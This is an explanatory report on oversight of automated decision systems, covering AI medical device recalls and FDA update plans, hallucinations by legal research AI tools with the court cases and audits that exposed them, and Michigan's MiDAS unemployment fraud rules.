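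Lee and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for the type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. The researchers suggest that investors may press these companies to launch early. Large companies may also be more careful about reporting faults, and the data are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

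A second study gives weaker support to the link between clinical evidence and recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices from authorisation to the end of August 2024. It counted 43 recalled devices, with a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall. The two studies cover slightly different periods, but that probably does not explain the whole gap between 43 and the first study's count of 60. Matching device names to recall records is error-prone, and each team did it differently.

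| Type of device | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No such study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

In the raw figures, devices without a reported study had nearly three times the recall rate of the others. But devices that combine software with hardware had almost six times the rate of software alone, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and many other differences. They estimated a hazard ratio of 1.39 for devices without a reported study, meaning that at any given time these devices were 39% more likely to have a recall than devices with one. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, so the data are compatible with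 no difference. The researchers still describe the hazard as higher because they had decided to accept any association that was at least 80% probable.

Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which may partly explain why they found a stronger link. Neither study can show that testing prevents recalls, since companies that pay for clinical studies may also build better products. The low recall rate for software alone does not necessarily mean that it is safer, because software errors can be harder to notice than hardware faults such as a cracked casing. A model that misses a few more cancers than it should can stay on sale for years without anyone noticing.

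### Why reports of single events miss systematic errors

Each entry in MAUDE describes something that happened to one device or one patient. Babic and colleagues give an example of a fault that no single entry can show. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The model has not malfunctioned, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of no disease. Now suppose the model gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients, and only 30 of them are ill. The model is badly wrong, since about 80 should have been ill, but none of the 70 healthy patients has anything to report that would distinguish their case from ordinary chance.

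Finding such a fault requires results for all the patients. MAUDE does not even record how many times each device has been used, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the number of reports.

Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 linked to 823 AI devices. A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor accounted for 594 of the reports. The researchers warn against concluding that these products are bad. The manufacturers may simply be diligent about reporting, and many of the glucose monitor reports describe user mistakes, such as testing with expired strips.

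The reports often lacked details that would help an investigator. None gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices generally. The classifications were also unreliable. Two reports recorded a death, but there was no sign in either case that the device had contributed to it. Another recorded an injury after a heart scan analysis wrongly came back negative, but the company traced the mistake to a human analyst rather than the software.

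Some problems produce no reports at all. Doctors who find a triage tool useless can ignore it, and few people would think to report that as a malfunction. Ren and colleagues found that only 14 of the 43 recalled devices had a matching report in MAUDE, and 22 had neither a report there nor a safety notice from any of 18 European countries. The researchers matched reports by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some. Still, the reports seem to have given little warning of many of the recalls.

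Babic and colleagues propose that makers also send the FDA a regular update, perhaps every three months. Makers would report whether the training data or conditions of use had changed, compare accuracy across groups of patients, and check that similar patients receive similar results. This is much closer to the monitoring that some hospitals do themselves. The researchers acknowledge that a maker may not know that its customers' patients have changed. Hospitals would therefore have to supply some of the data.

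### Agreeing updates in advance

A maker that finds a systematic error in a cleared device can correct it without a new application if the change is small, but normally needs one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can easily count as such a change. The maker must then either spend months on paperwork or leave the old version in use.

A predetermined change control plan lets the maker of a device release updates that follow the plan without a new application. The maker describes these future updates when it first applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the plan with the rest of the application. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects.

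FDA issued its current, nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025 to replace a version from the previous December. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, write that the guidance covers all the main routes to market and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application.

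The FDA may issue more guidance. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that the agency's priorities for 2026 included finishing a separate document on change plans for medical devices in general. AI is again on the agency's list for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The agency has also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. In response, the telehealth trade group ATA Action called for change plans for these devices too, according to Pennic (2026) in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*.

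### One plan, step by step

Suppose a company sells a program that detects bleeding on brain scans and wants to retrain it every year. (The company and all the figures are invented.)

The first part of its plan lists the changes. The company will retrain the model on new scans from its customers, but the program will still take the same kind of scan, look for the same condition and serve the same kinds of patients. The plan would not cover detecting other kinds of stroke or reading children's scans.

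The second part is the protocol for each update. Two radiologists will label the new scans without seeing the program's answers. The company will reserve 600 scans with confirmed bleeds for testing and keep them from the engineers who train the model. A new version must catch at least 540 of the 600, which is what the original version caught. It must also catch at least 51 of the 60 bleeds on scans from portable machines, because a version could pass the overall test while doing badly on those scans. The protocol sets a matching limit on false alarms. It also explains how the company will tell hospitals what has changed, and how it will return them to the old version if the new one does badly.

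The third part describes the risks. The main one is that retraining raises accuracy overall but lowers it for one kind of scan. The company cites the separate test for portable machines as its safeguard.

The FDA accepts the plan. A year later, the company retrains the model and runs the tests.

| Scans with a bleed | Caught by old version | Caught by new version | Minimum in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
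| All 600 | 540 (90%) | 552 (92%) | 540 |
| The 60 from portable machines | 54 (90%) | 48 (80%) | 51 |

The new version is better overall, but it fails the second test, so the company cannot release it under the plan. This is probably the right result, because a score of 48 or lower would occur less than 2% of the time if the true sensitivity on portable machines were still 90%. The old version stays in use while the company collects more scans from portable machines for another attempt. It should test that attempt on fresh scans, because a company that keeps retrying on the same ones will eventually pass by luck.

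The example also shows why minimums are hard to choose. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% has about a 7% chance of catching fewer than 51 bleeds out of 60. If the plan set the same minimum for ten groups of 60, it would block a good update about half the time. Testing 600 bleeds in each group would almost remove this problem, but the company would need 6,000 confirmed bleeds. Twenty hospitals that each find one bleed a day would take 300 days to supply them.

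### The case for advance plans and the objections to them

The argument for letting medical algorithms change predates the guidance. In *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*, a 2019 article in *Science*, Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen asked whether a regulator should authorise only the version of an algorithm it has examined, or also allow the algorithm to adapt afterwards. Drugs rarely raise this question because they do not improve with use, whereas an algorithm can learn from new patients, and much of that benefit is lost if the regulator does not allow it to change.

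Freezing an algorithm does not protect it from dataset shift. The authors warned that small, unnoticed changes in a model or its data can cause large mistakes, and they wanted regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring than on planning future updates.

That preference points to the main weakness of advance plans, which cover only the changes that a maker has foreseen. They suit dataset shift better than a wrong proxy target, because makers know that patients will change and that retraining may help. If the health-needs algorithm had been a regulated device with a plan for yearly retraining, the plan would have allowed its maker to predict costs more and more accurately, which would not have fixed the error. Predicting illness instead would have been a different purpose and would probably have needed a new application.

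Another objection is that the maker runs the tests and decides whether its own update has passed. The FDA has agreed to the method but does not check the results before release. How much this matters depends on how precise the plan is. A promise to "maintain performance" would leave the maker nearly free to decide what passes, unlike a requirement to detect at least 51 of 60 bleeds.

Plans also use the original device as their baseline, and the evidence for that device may be thin, so showing that an update is no worse than the original may not show that it benefits patients. Only three of more than 1,300 AI devices with FDA clearance had been evaluated for their effect on patient outcomes, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026).

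Updates sometimes cause the fault. Chen and colleagues attribute seven of the 162 AI recalls to software changes or poor control over them. It is impossible to say whether seven is many without knowing how many updates makers released. But a plan that sets out tests beforehand seems more likely to prevent such mistakes than an informal decision that a change is too small to need an application.

The plans have had little chance to do good or harm so far. RAPS reports that a study of AI devices between 2023 and 2025 found that most makers were not using the plans, and called this a "missed opportunity". Makers may see little point in committing to detailed tests if they do not expect to retrain.

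### ECRI's reporting network

The nonprofit ECRI, which investigates the safety of medical technology, has run a confidential reporting network since 1972 and extended it to AI in August 2026. Clinicians and hospitals can now report wrong outputs and near misses as well as injuries, according to Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*. ECRI's engineers and clinical specialists investigate each report and follow up with the hospital for more information. If other hospitals may be at risk, ECRI sends a warning with steps to take.

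The follow-up calls could fill many of the gaps that Babic and colleagues found in MAUDE. The network also accepts reports on tools that the FDA may not regulate as devices, such as the "ambient scribes" that draft notes from a recorded conversation. Ambient scribes were the AI tools that respondents most often came across in ECRI's survey of 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality and safety. Of the respondents, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are percentages of respondents, not of AI outputs, so they do not give an error rate.

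But the network, like MAUDE, depends on someone noticing that a particular output was wrong. Similar reports from several hospitals might help ECRI identify a systematic error, but only if the error is visible in single cases.

ECRI's newer project is better suited to that kind of fault. In November 2026 its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced that the FDA had given it a contract to help develop a way of measuring how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. ECRI (2026) confirmed the contract in December. Participating hospitals will supply 12 months of real-use data, and ECRI will test some of the devices in its own laboratory. It plans to publish the results on a public website, where regulators, manufacturers and hospitals can look for early signs of trouble.

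With data from many hospitals, ECRI could count correct results, which event reports leave out, as well as wrong ones. The usefulness of these counts will depend largely on whether hospitals can supply reliable diagnoses to compare with the outputs, and whether enough hospitals take part to allow separate results for small groups of patients. Schabacker gave no timetable and named no hospitals when he announced the contract.

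### Who may switch a device off and who may restart it

None of these systems works fast enough to help a doctor who sees a device going wrong during an operation. Schabacker advised hospitals to settle "who has the authority" to intervene before they start using an AI tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides that authority into three decisions: overriding the device immediately, suspending it across a unit, and returning it to use.

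The same person should not necessarily decide when to override a device, when to suspend it and when to restart it. A surgeon or nurse at the bedside has to be able to override it without asking permission. Suspending it for a whole unit affects other patients, who may be safer with the device than without it, so someone who knows the fallback should make that decision. Restarting it requires evidence that the fault is gone, and the people who depend on the device every day may be too eager to have it back. Hospitals can easily overlook the decision to restart, and the published accounts of Michigan's sepsis alert omit how the hospital made it.

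Schabacker also doubted that requiring a clinician to look at every output gives much protection. A radiologist may only glance at an X-ray that the AI has already analyzed. He argued that hospitals should decide what the reviewer has to check, and then audit how often reviewers catch serious errors. Drills would also help, since a rule about who may suspend a device is of little use if the night staff don't know it.

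### Clearances that expire

Under the present rules, a cleared device stays on the market until someone shows a problem with it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA give AI devices that companies have not tested prospectively a temporary clearance, which would lapse unless the maker produced data confirming that the device worked. In a press release quoted by Optometry Times (2025), Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, called for either proper human studies before sale or "approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work".

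An expiry date is attractive because it does not depend on anyone noticing a fault. A maker would have to look for systematic errors to keep selling, and a lack of complaints would no longer count in its favour. The evidence should not be hard to collect for common conditions, since a maker can pool results from all its customers.

The recall figures are a less convincing argument for expiry dates for clearances. Of the devices recalled in their first five years, survival estimates put about 40% of first recalls in the first year and about 80% within three years. A three-year clearance would therefore expire after most of these recalls had already happened. Prospective testing before sale would address early failures more directly, though it would also delay devices that work. Expiry dates make more sense as a defence against errors that never lead to a recall.

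Clearances that expire could also do harm. If a clearance lapsed because a small company ran out of money for studies, hospitals would lose a device that might work well, and patients would have to rely on whatever came before it. Makers of devices for rare diseases might need many years to gather enough cases. The FDA could set longer periods for such devices, or let existing customers keep using them while barring new sales, but either option would expose some patients to an untested device for longer.

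## Legal research tools that invent or misstate cases

No US agency clears legal research software before it goes on sale, and none can recall it as the FDA can recall a medical device. If a tool invents a case or misstates a real one, the courts hold whoever filed the error responsible. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had listed 2,334 court decisions involving such errors by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

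### United States v. Farris

In October 2025 a court-appointed lawyer filed an appeal brief for a criminal defendant named Farris in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is an AI assistant in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research platform, so the judges suspected that software had written the brief. They then found three problem citations, according to an extract from their opinion in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). One attributed a quotation to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines, and another stated that the Sixth Circuit had ruled for defendants "on similar facts".

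The lawyer admitted using CoCounsel for this brief and for a later reply. According to the opinion in *United States v. Farris*, a staff member uploaded documents from the trial court to produce a first draft, and the lawyer then spent six hours adding to it in the same file. His office had acquired the program only that August, and he had never used it this way for an appeal.

In April 2026 the court removed the lawyer from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). It also appointed a new lawyer and restarted the briefing, so the client lost months through no fault of his own (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1572*). The cases in the original briefs were real, but the briefs contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The judges wrote that citing real cases "does not absolve him", in a passage reprinted in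 LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*.

This case shows that CoCounsel can make such mistakes even though it is connected to a real law library, and that a lawyer can work on the draft for six hours without removing them. One case is not enough to establish how often CoCounsel makes them.

### How a research tool writes an answer

To make invented citations less likely, legal research tools search a library of documents before a language model writes the answer. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation, and *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The software converts the lawyer's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for documents whose numbers are similar. It gives the question and the best matches to the language model, which can consult those documents as it writes the answer.

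A legal research tool can invent citations even when every case in its library is real, because the model does not have to copy from the search results it was given. It may combine the name of one case with the date of another, or add a case that was not in the results. Magesh and colleagues cite a 2024 report that LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, had cited cases decided in 2025. A provider can catch most of these inventions by looking up every citation in its own library before showing the answer.

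Misstatements of real cases are harder to prevent because they can begin in either step. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated concept with a similar name. When they asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case decided by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff was named William Luther.

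Similar wording is a poor guide to legal authority. A decision that a higher court has overruled may match a question more closely than the ruling that replaced it, and both stay in the library the tool searches. Two competing products, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the US Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. This systematic error affects questions on which the law has changed.

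A model can misread a case even when it has the right document. A court's opinion sets out each side's arguments before giving the court's own view, so the model can attribute to the court something the opinion only describes. For example, Westlaw's tool reported that the court in a case about the online game Second Life had recognised players' rights in their digital creations, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the company that ran the game.

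### Why a misstated case is harder to catch

A lawyer can catch an invented case by searching for its citation in a legal database and finding nothing. A false quotation takes a little longer to catch because the lawyer has to open the case and search for the words. To catch a misstated ruling, the lawyer has to read the opinion, separate the court's decision from the parties' arguments, and check that no later court has changed the rule.

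In one answer, Lexis+ AI wrongly stated that police in California may search a car without a warrant if the driver cannot produce identification. It named *Arturo D.*, a case that had allowed such a search, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. But *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.*, so the answer was the opposite of the law. A quick check could miss this error, because *Lopez* exists, the link to it works, and it deals with the same question.

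Software that warns lawyers about overruled cases does not solve the problem of misstated cases, because a misstated case can still be good law. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that KeyCite, Westlaw's service for checking whether a case is still good law, will not flag a real case merely because it is cited for the wrong proposition. A quick skim may also seem to confirm the citation, because the case involves a related area of law.

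In numerous answers, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which made the answers even harder to check. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool generated its text first, then added citations and suppressed any that carried a warning flag. If so, a feature meant to keep bad cases out of the answer removed the reader's best clue that the statement was wrong.

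*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incomplete correction in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. In January, the defendants told the court that their opponents' brief contained invented quotations. The next day, the opposing lawyers admitted using AI without checking its citations and filed a corrected brief. They had removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A search for the quoted words would have exposed the first version but not the second.

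### The Stanford audit of 2024

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, were the first to systematically test commercial legal research tools, in a study published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. They tested products from spring 2024, so the results are now historical, but the method is still a good model for auditing a product from outside.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions. Eighty were general, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 depended on place or date, such as questions on which federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistaken premise. The team registered the questions publicly in March 2024, before running them (with one exception), so that nobody could accuse it of choosing questions the tools got wrong.

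The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not support. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave correct information without a source. To check whether the grades depended on the grader, a fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85.4% of them.

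| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model tested without a search tool. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it so often gave incomplete answers. It searched articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not cases. About 46% of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for mistakes and gave lawyers more to check.

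The tools displayed the documents they had found, so the researchers could often work out the likely cause of an error. The next table gives, for each tool, the share of hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. An answer could have several causes.

| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
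| The model reasoned badly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

By these figures, better search would have helped LexisNexis most, while Westlaw most needed a model that interpreted its sources more accurately. A count of wrong answers alone would not have shown this difference.

With 202 questions, Westlaw's 33% could be off by about six percentage points in either direction by chance. A more serious limit is that the researchers chose difficult questions to test the providers' claim that searching had solved the problem, and they state that their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday legal work. They also noticed the tools' answers changing during the study, and warn that a provider could correct its tool's answers to published test questions without correcting the underlying fault.

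### The dispute over access and the age of the results

Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research three times. The researchers' first results, published in May 2024, covered only one of the company's tools, Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters then gave them access to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, and they added its results within days. Its hallucination rate was nearly twice that of Ask Practical Law AI.

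Both companies disputed the findings. LLRX reports that Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower error rate and offered to help develop benchmarks. It may have been right, since ordinary questions are probably easier than the ones the researchers used. But a law firm can't examine an undisclosed internal test, and the products' terms of use limited testing by outsiders. LexisNexis prohibited automated access, so the researchers had to paste in each question by hand.

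The main objection to the study now is its age. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the tests, and the study did not include the August 2025 version of CoCounsel or LexisNexis's newer assistant, Protégé. Charlotin, in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, calls it "a very nice study" but "old and outdated", and criticizes people who still cite its figures against the vendors in 2026. He considers today's tools much better, but rejects the claim that newer methods have ended hallucination, because hallucinations keep occurring in practice. *Farris* is an example.

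Vendors have changed their claims as well as their products. LexisNexis originally promised "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" in an article that now has "Trustworthy" in its title instead. Charlotin found a case in which a lawyer who had filed false citations quoted the original promise in his defence, but the court still fined him $3,500. Thomson Reuters wrote in 2023 that it avoided hallucinations, and later wrote that it reduced them. Harvey, a newer company, published its own hallucination rate and a benchmark in 2024. Other vendors could do the same, although a vendor's test of its own product is weaker evidence than an independent test.

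### What a count of court decisions can show

Charlotin's database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). His page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 six months later. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK by October.

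The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, usually false citations. Charlotin also includes a few decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved, but he leaves out accusations on which the court did not rule. The database cannot include errors that a lawyer corrected before filing or that nobody noticed, or bad advice that never reached a court. Most of the decisions concern people who represented themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The database sometimes lists the tool as unidentified, so readers can infer little about any one product from the total.

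Like the FDA's device reports, the database does not record how often people use the tools, so a rising count does not necessarily mean a rising error rate. If three times as many people use a tool and its error rate falls by half, the number of bad filings still rises by half. The count also depends on how carefully judges and opposing lawyers check filings.

The same caution applies now that the count seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first seven and a half weeks of the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, which is plausible, but the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow, because courts take time to rule (in *Farris*, more than five months passed between the brief and the decision) and he keeps finding older decisions. The four figures total 1,390, which leaves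 944 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than the database contained at the end of 2025. Some of the fall could also come from a shift towards errors that courts are less likely to notice. In February, the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, remarked that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

Measuring an error rate requires a sample of all filings, including those without errors. Sobel, Liu and Park built such a sample from millions of US legal filings between 2015 and 2025, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). They found that about 6% of the citations were defective in every year, including the years before ChatGPT, and detected no rise.

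This is a useful corrective to the headlines, but it does not show that AI has done no harm. If AI had added one invented case for every thousand citations, the defective share would have risen only from 6.0% to 6.1%, and ordinary typing mistakes could easily hide a change that small. The researchers stress how hard it is to tell an AI's invention from a human error in such a large sample. Their measure of invalid citations would also miss a real, correctly cited case that does not support the argument.

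### Sanctions and duties to check

Courts have mostly responded by punishing individual lawyers. The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers filed a brief with at least six cases invented by ChatGPT. When challenged, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Penalties since then have varied widely. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for failing to check a reply brief written largely by AI and for not being candid about it afterwards. The next month, a federal court in Oregon imposed more than $100,000 on another lawyer, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal prosecutor had filed a brief with invented quotations and misstated rulings. The court only reprimanded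 him publicly because he had already suffered professionally. Kegler Brown, a law firm, compares *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, which a different appeals court decided four days earlier. Both courts required lawyers to verify what AI writes, but they disagreed about how severely to treat lawyers who don't.

These decisions rest on duties that predate the technology. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, lawyers must be competent and must supervise the work of nonlawyer assistants. The *Farris* court relied on the duty to supervise because the lawyer had left the AI work to his staff.

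Some courts have added their own rules. By May 2024 more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. A newer approach is to require lawyers to check their citations regardless of which tool they used. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one southern US state amended its court rules in 2026 (No. SC2026-0673) to require anyone filing a document to verify that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Sobel, Liu and Park would probably approve, since they argue that courts should treat a bad citation the same way whether a person or a machine produced it. But the rule's effect depends largely on how judges read "accurately cited". If it means only that the name, volume and page are right, a lawyer could comply and still file a brief like the one in *Leiske*.

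### Whether checking by lawyers is enough

By checking a tool's work, a lawyer can find the right answer before any harm occurs. Court decisions are public, whereas a doctor cannot look up whether a patient has a hidden infection. Hicks describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project for comparing AI's work with court records. The opposing side also has good reason to check. An article in Above the Law therefore blames the lawyers, not the tools, for the fake cases that reach court. Thomson Reuters similarly calls such errors "easily avoidable" if lawyers verify their material, though it sells these tools and has an interest in that conclusion. Checking also catches human mistakes, which Sobel, Liu and Park found to be common.

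This argument is convincing for invented cases. Looking up 20 citations at a minute each takes 20 minutes, and no lawyer has a good excuse for skipping it. The argument is weaker for misstatements, because reading 20 cases at 15 minutes each takes five hours, which uses up much of the time the tool saved. As Magesh and colleagues describe it, lawyers can either check everything and lose the efficiency they paid for, or rely on a tool whose particular risks they do not know. Many will check only part of the answer when they are short of time, and human reviewers miss errors even when they do look.

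Punishing the lawyer also does not fix the tool. Thomson Reuters was not a party to *Farris*, and removing the lawyer from the case did not stop CoCounsel from giving the next customer a similar false quotation. Each judge sees one brief, so a fault that affects a hundred lawyers looks like a hundred unrelated cases of carelessness. Charlotin's database collects some of these cases, but it is one researcher's project and cannot make a provider investigate. If a provider corrects a fault, customers who already received the wrong answer may never hear of it, whereas the maker of a recalled medical device has to contact the hospitals that use it.

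Fines and professional discipline are also designed for lawyers, but most of the people in the database didn't have one. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may have no access to a commercial legal database and little idea how to tell a court's ruling from the arguments made to it. A more accurate tool would help them more than a stricter duty to check its output.

Providers could prevent some errors for all their customers at once. A program can check whether each quotation appears word for word in the cited document and withhold any that does not, which would stop false quotations like those in *Farris* at almost no cost. No such simple test exists for misstated rulings. Measuring how often a tool misstates them requires repeated audits like the Stanford one, with current versions and new questions, and the Stanford researchers needed the provider's consent to test Westlaw's tool. Law firms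 and courts buy these products and could require in their contracts that providers permit independent testing. Lawyers' duty would not change, but they would have some evidence about which answers they most need to read closely.

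## Michigan's automated fraud findings: a late pause and the repair of past decisions

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to find discrepancies in claimants' records, decide whether they amounted to fraud and collect the penalties. Many of the people accused learned of the accusation only after the deadline for appealing had passed. The agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015, after 22 months. By the time it finished reviewing its past decisions two years later, it had reversed about 44,000 of them.

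MiDAS followed written "logic trees", chains of if-then rules, rather than a learned model. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes these rules in detail in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). As with the health-needs algorithm, the main faults in MiDAS were errors in the specification rather than software bugs. The program did what the agency wanted, and it repeated these errors for everyone whose records fitted the rules.

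### How the rules produced fraud findings

Michigan adopted MiDAS to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). CSG, a consulting firm that managed the project, also wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh.

MiDAS compared claimants' reports with wage records from their employers. The agency asked employers to list a worker's pay for each of the 13 weeks in a quarter, but some gave only the total. In those cases, MiDAS divided the total evenly across all 13 weeks, a practice called income spreading.

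Suppose a worker earns $10,400 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and truthfully reports no earnings while collecting $300 a week in benefits for the other eight. If the employer reports only the quarterly total, MiDAS spreads it evenly across all 13 weeks, at $800 a week, so the worker appears to have hidden eight weeks of wages. The state would demand the $2,400 in benefits back and add a penalty of four times that amount, for a total of $12,000 before interest.

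One claimant, Khadija Cole, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. The agency demanded $4,706 in benefits and an $18,824 penalty.

Under Michigan law, fraud requires an intentional misstatement or omission, so a discrepancy alone does not prove it. MiDAS tested for intent with a questionnaire that asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information and, with a choice of eight answers, why they had felt entitled to benefits. If the claimant chose "I needed the money", or answered that someone else had filed or certified the claim, MiDAS found intentional fraud, even if the claimant had denied intentionally giving false information.

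MiDAS also found fraud if the claimant did not answer its questionnaire within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Many people had no reason to expect a questionnaire, because MiDAS examined claims from up to six years earlier. It put the questionnaire in the claimant's online benefits account and sent an email that did not mention fraud. If claimants had chosen paper, it mailed the questionnaire to their last known address, and it kept using addresses from which the post office had returned earlier letters.

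Some claimants probably could have seen the questionnaire, but ignoring an email is not evidence that someone lied about a benefits claim. The lead plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails, and someone checked her account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding.

### From the first warnings to the shutdown

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against using the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". A later ruling in the same case, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, does not make clear whether he gave it to Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, to her predecessor or to both.

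Appeals provided a clearer signal. Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), which cites a February 2016 state audit. The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, as FOX 17 reported in *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), but it had begun to form before MiDAS started, so its size is weak evidence about the software. The 8% rate is much stronger evidence, even if the people who appealed tended to have good cases.

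Each judge saw only individual appeals, and only about 7% of the fraud cases were resolved on appeal. The agency was better placed to notice the pattern because it was a party to every case.

In April 2015 claimants sued state officials in federal court (*Zynda*). In July the state's Auditor General criticised the agency's handling of returned mail. Agency staff also warned Moffet-Massey that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic findings switched off. Their last day was 7 August, according to Government Technology. Three days later, Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) reported a "mounting chorus of critics", including the law professor Steve Gray, who became the agency's director in 2019, according to Bridge Michigan.

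The error therefore continued for more than three months after the lawsuit was filed, and for longer if Geskey's warning counts as the first sign. During that time, on 27 May, the agency issued its fraud finding against Cahoo and demanded $35,475 in repayment and penalties. On 16 June it seized the tax refund of Grant Bauserman, who had appealed on time. The agency later admitted it was wrong in his case.

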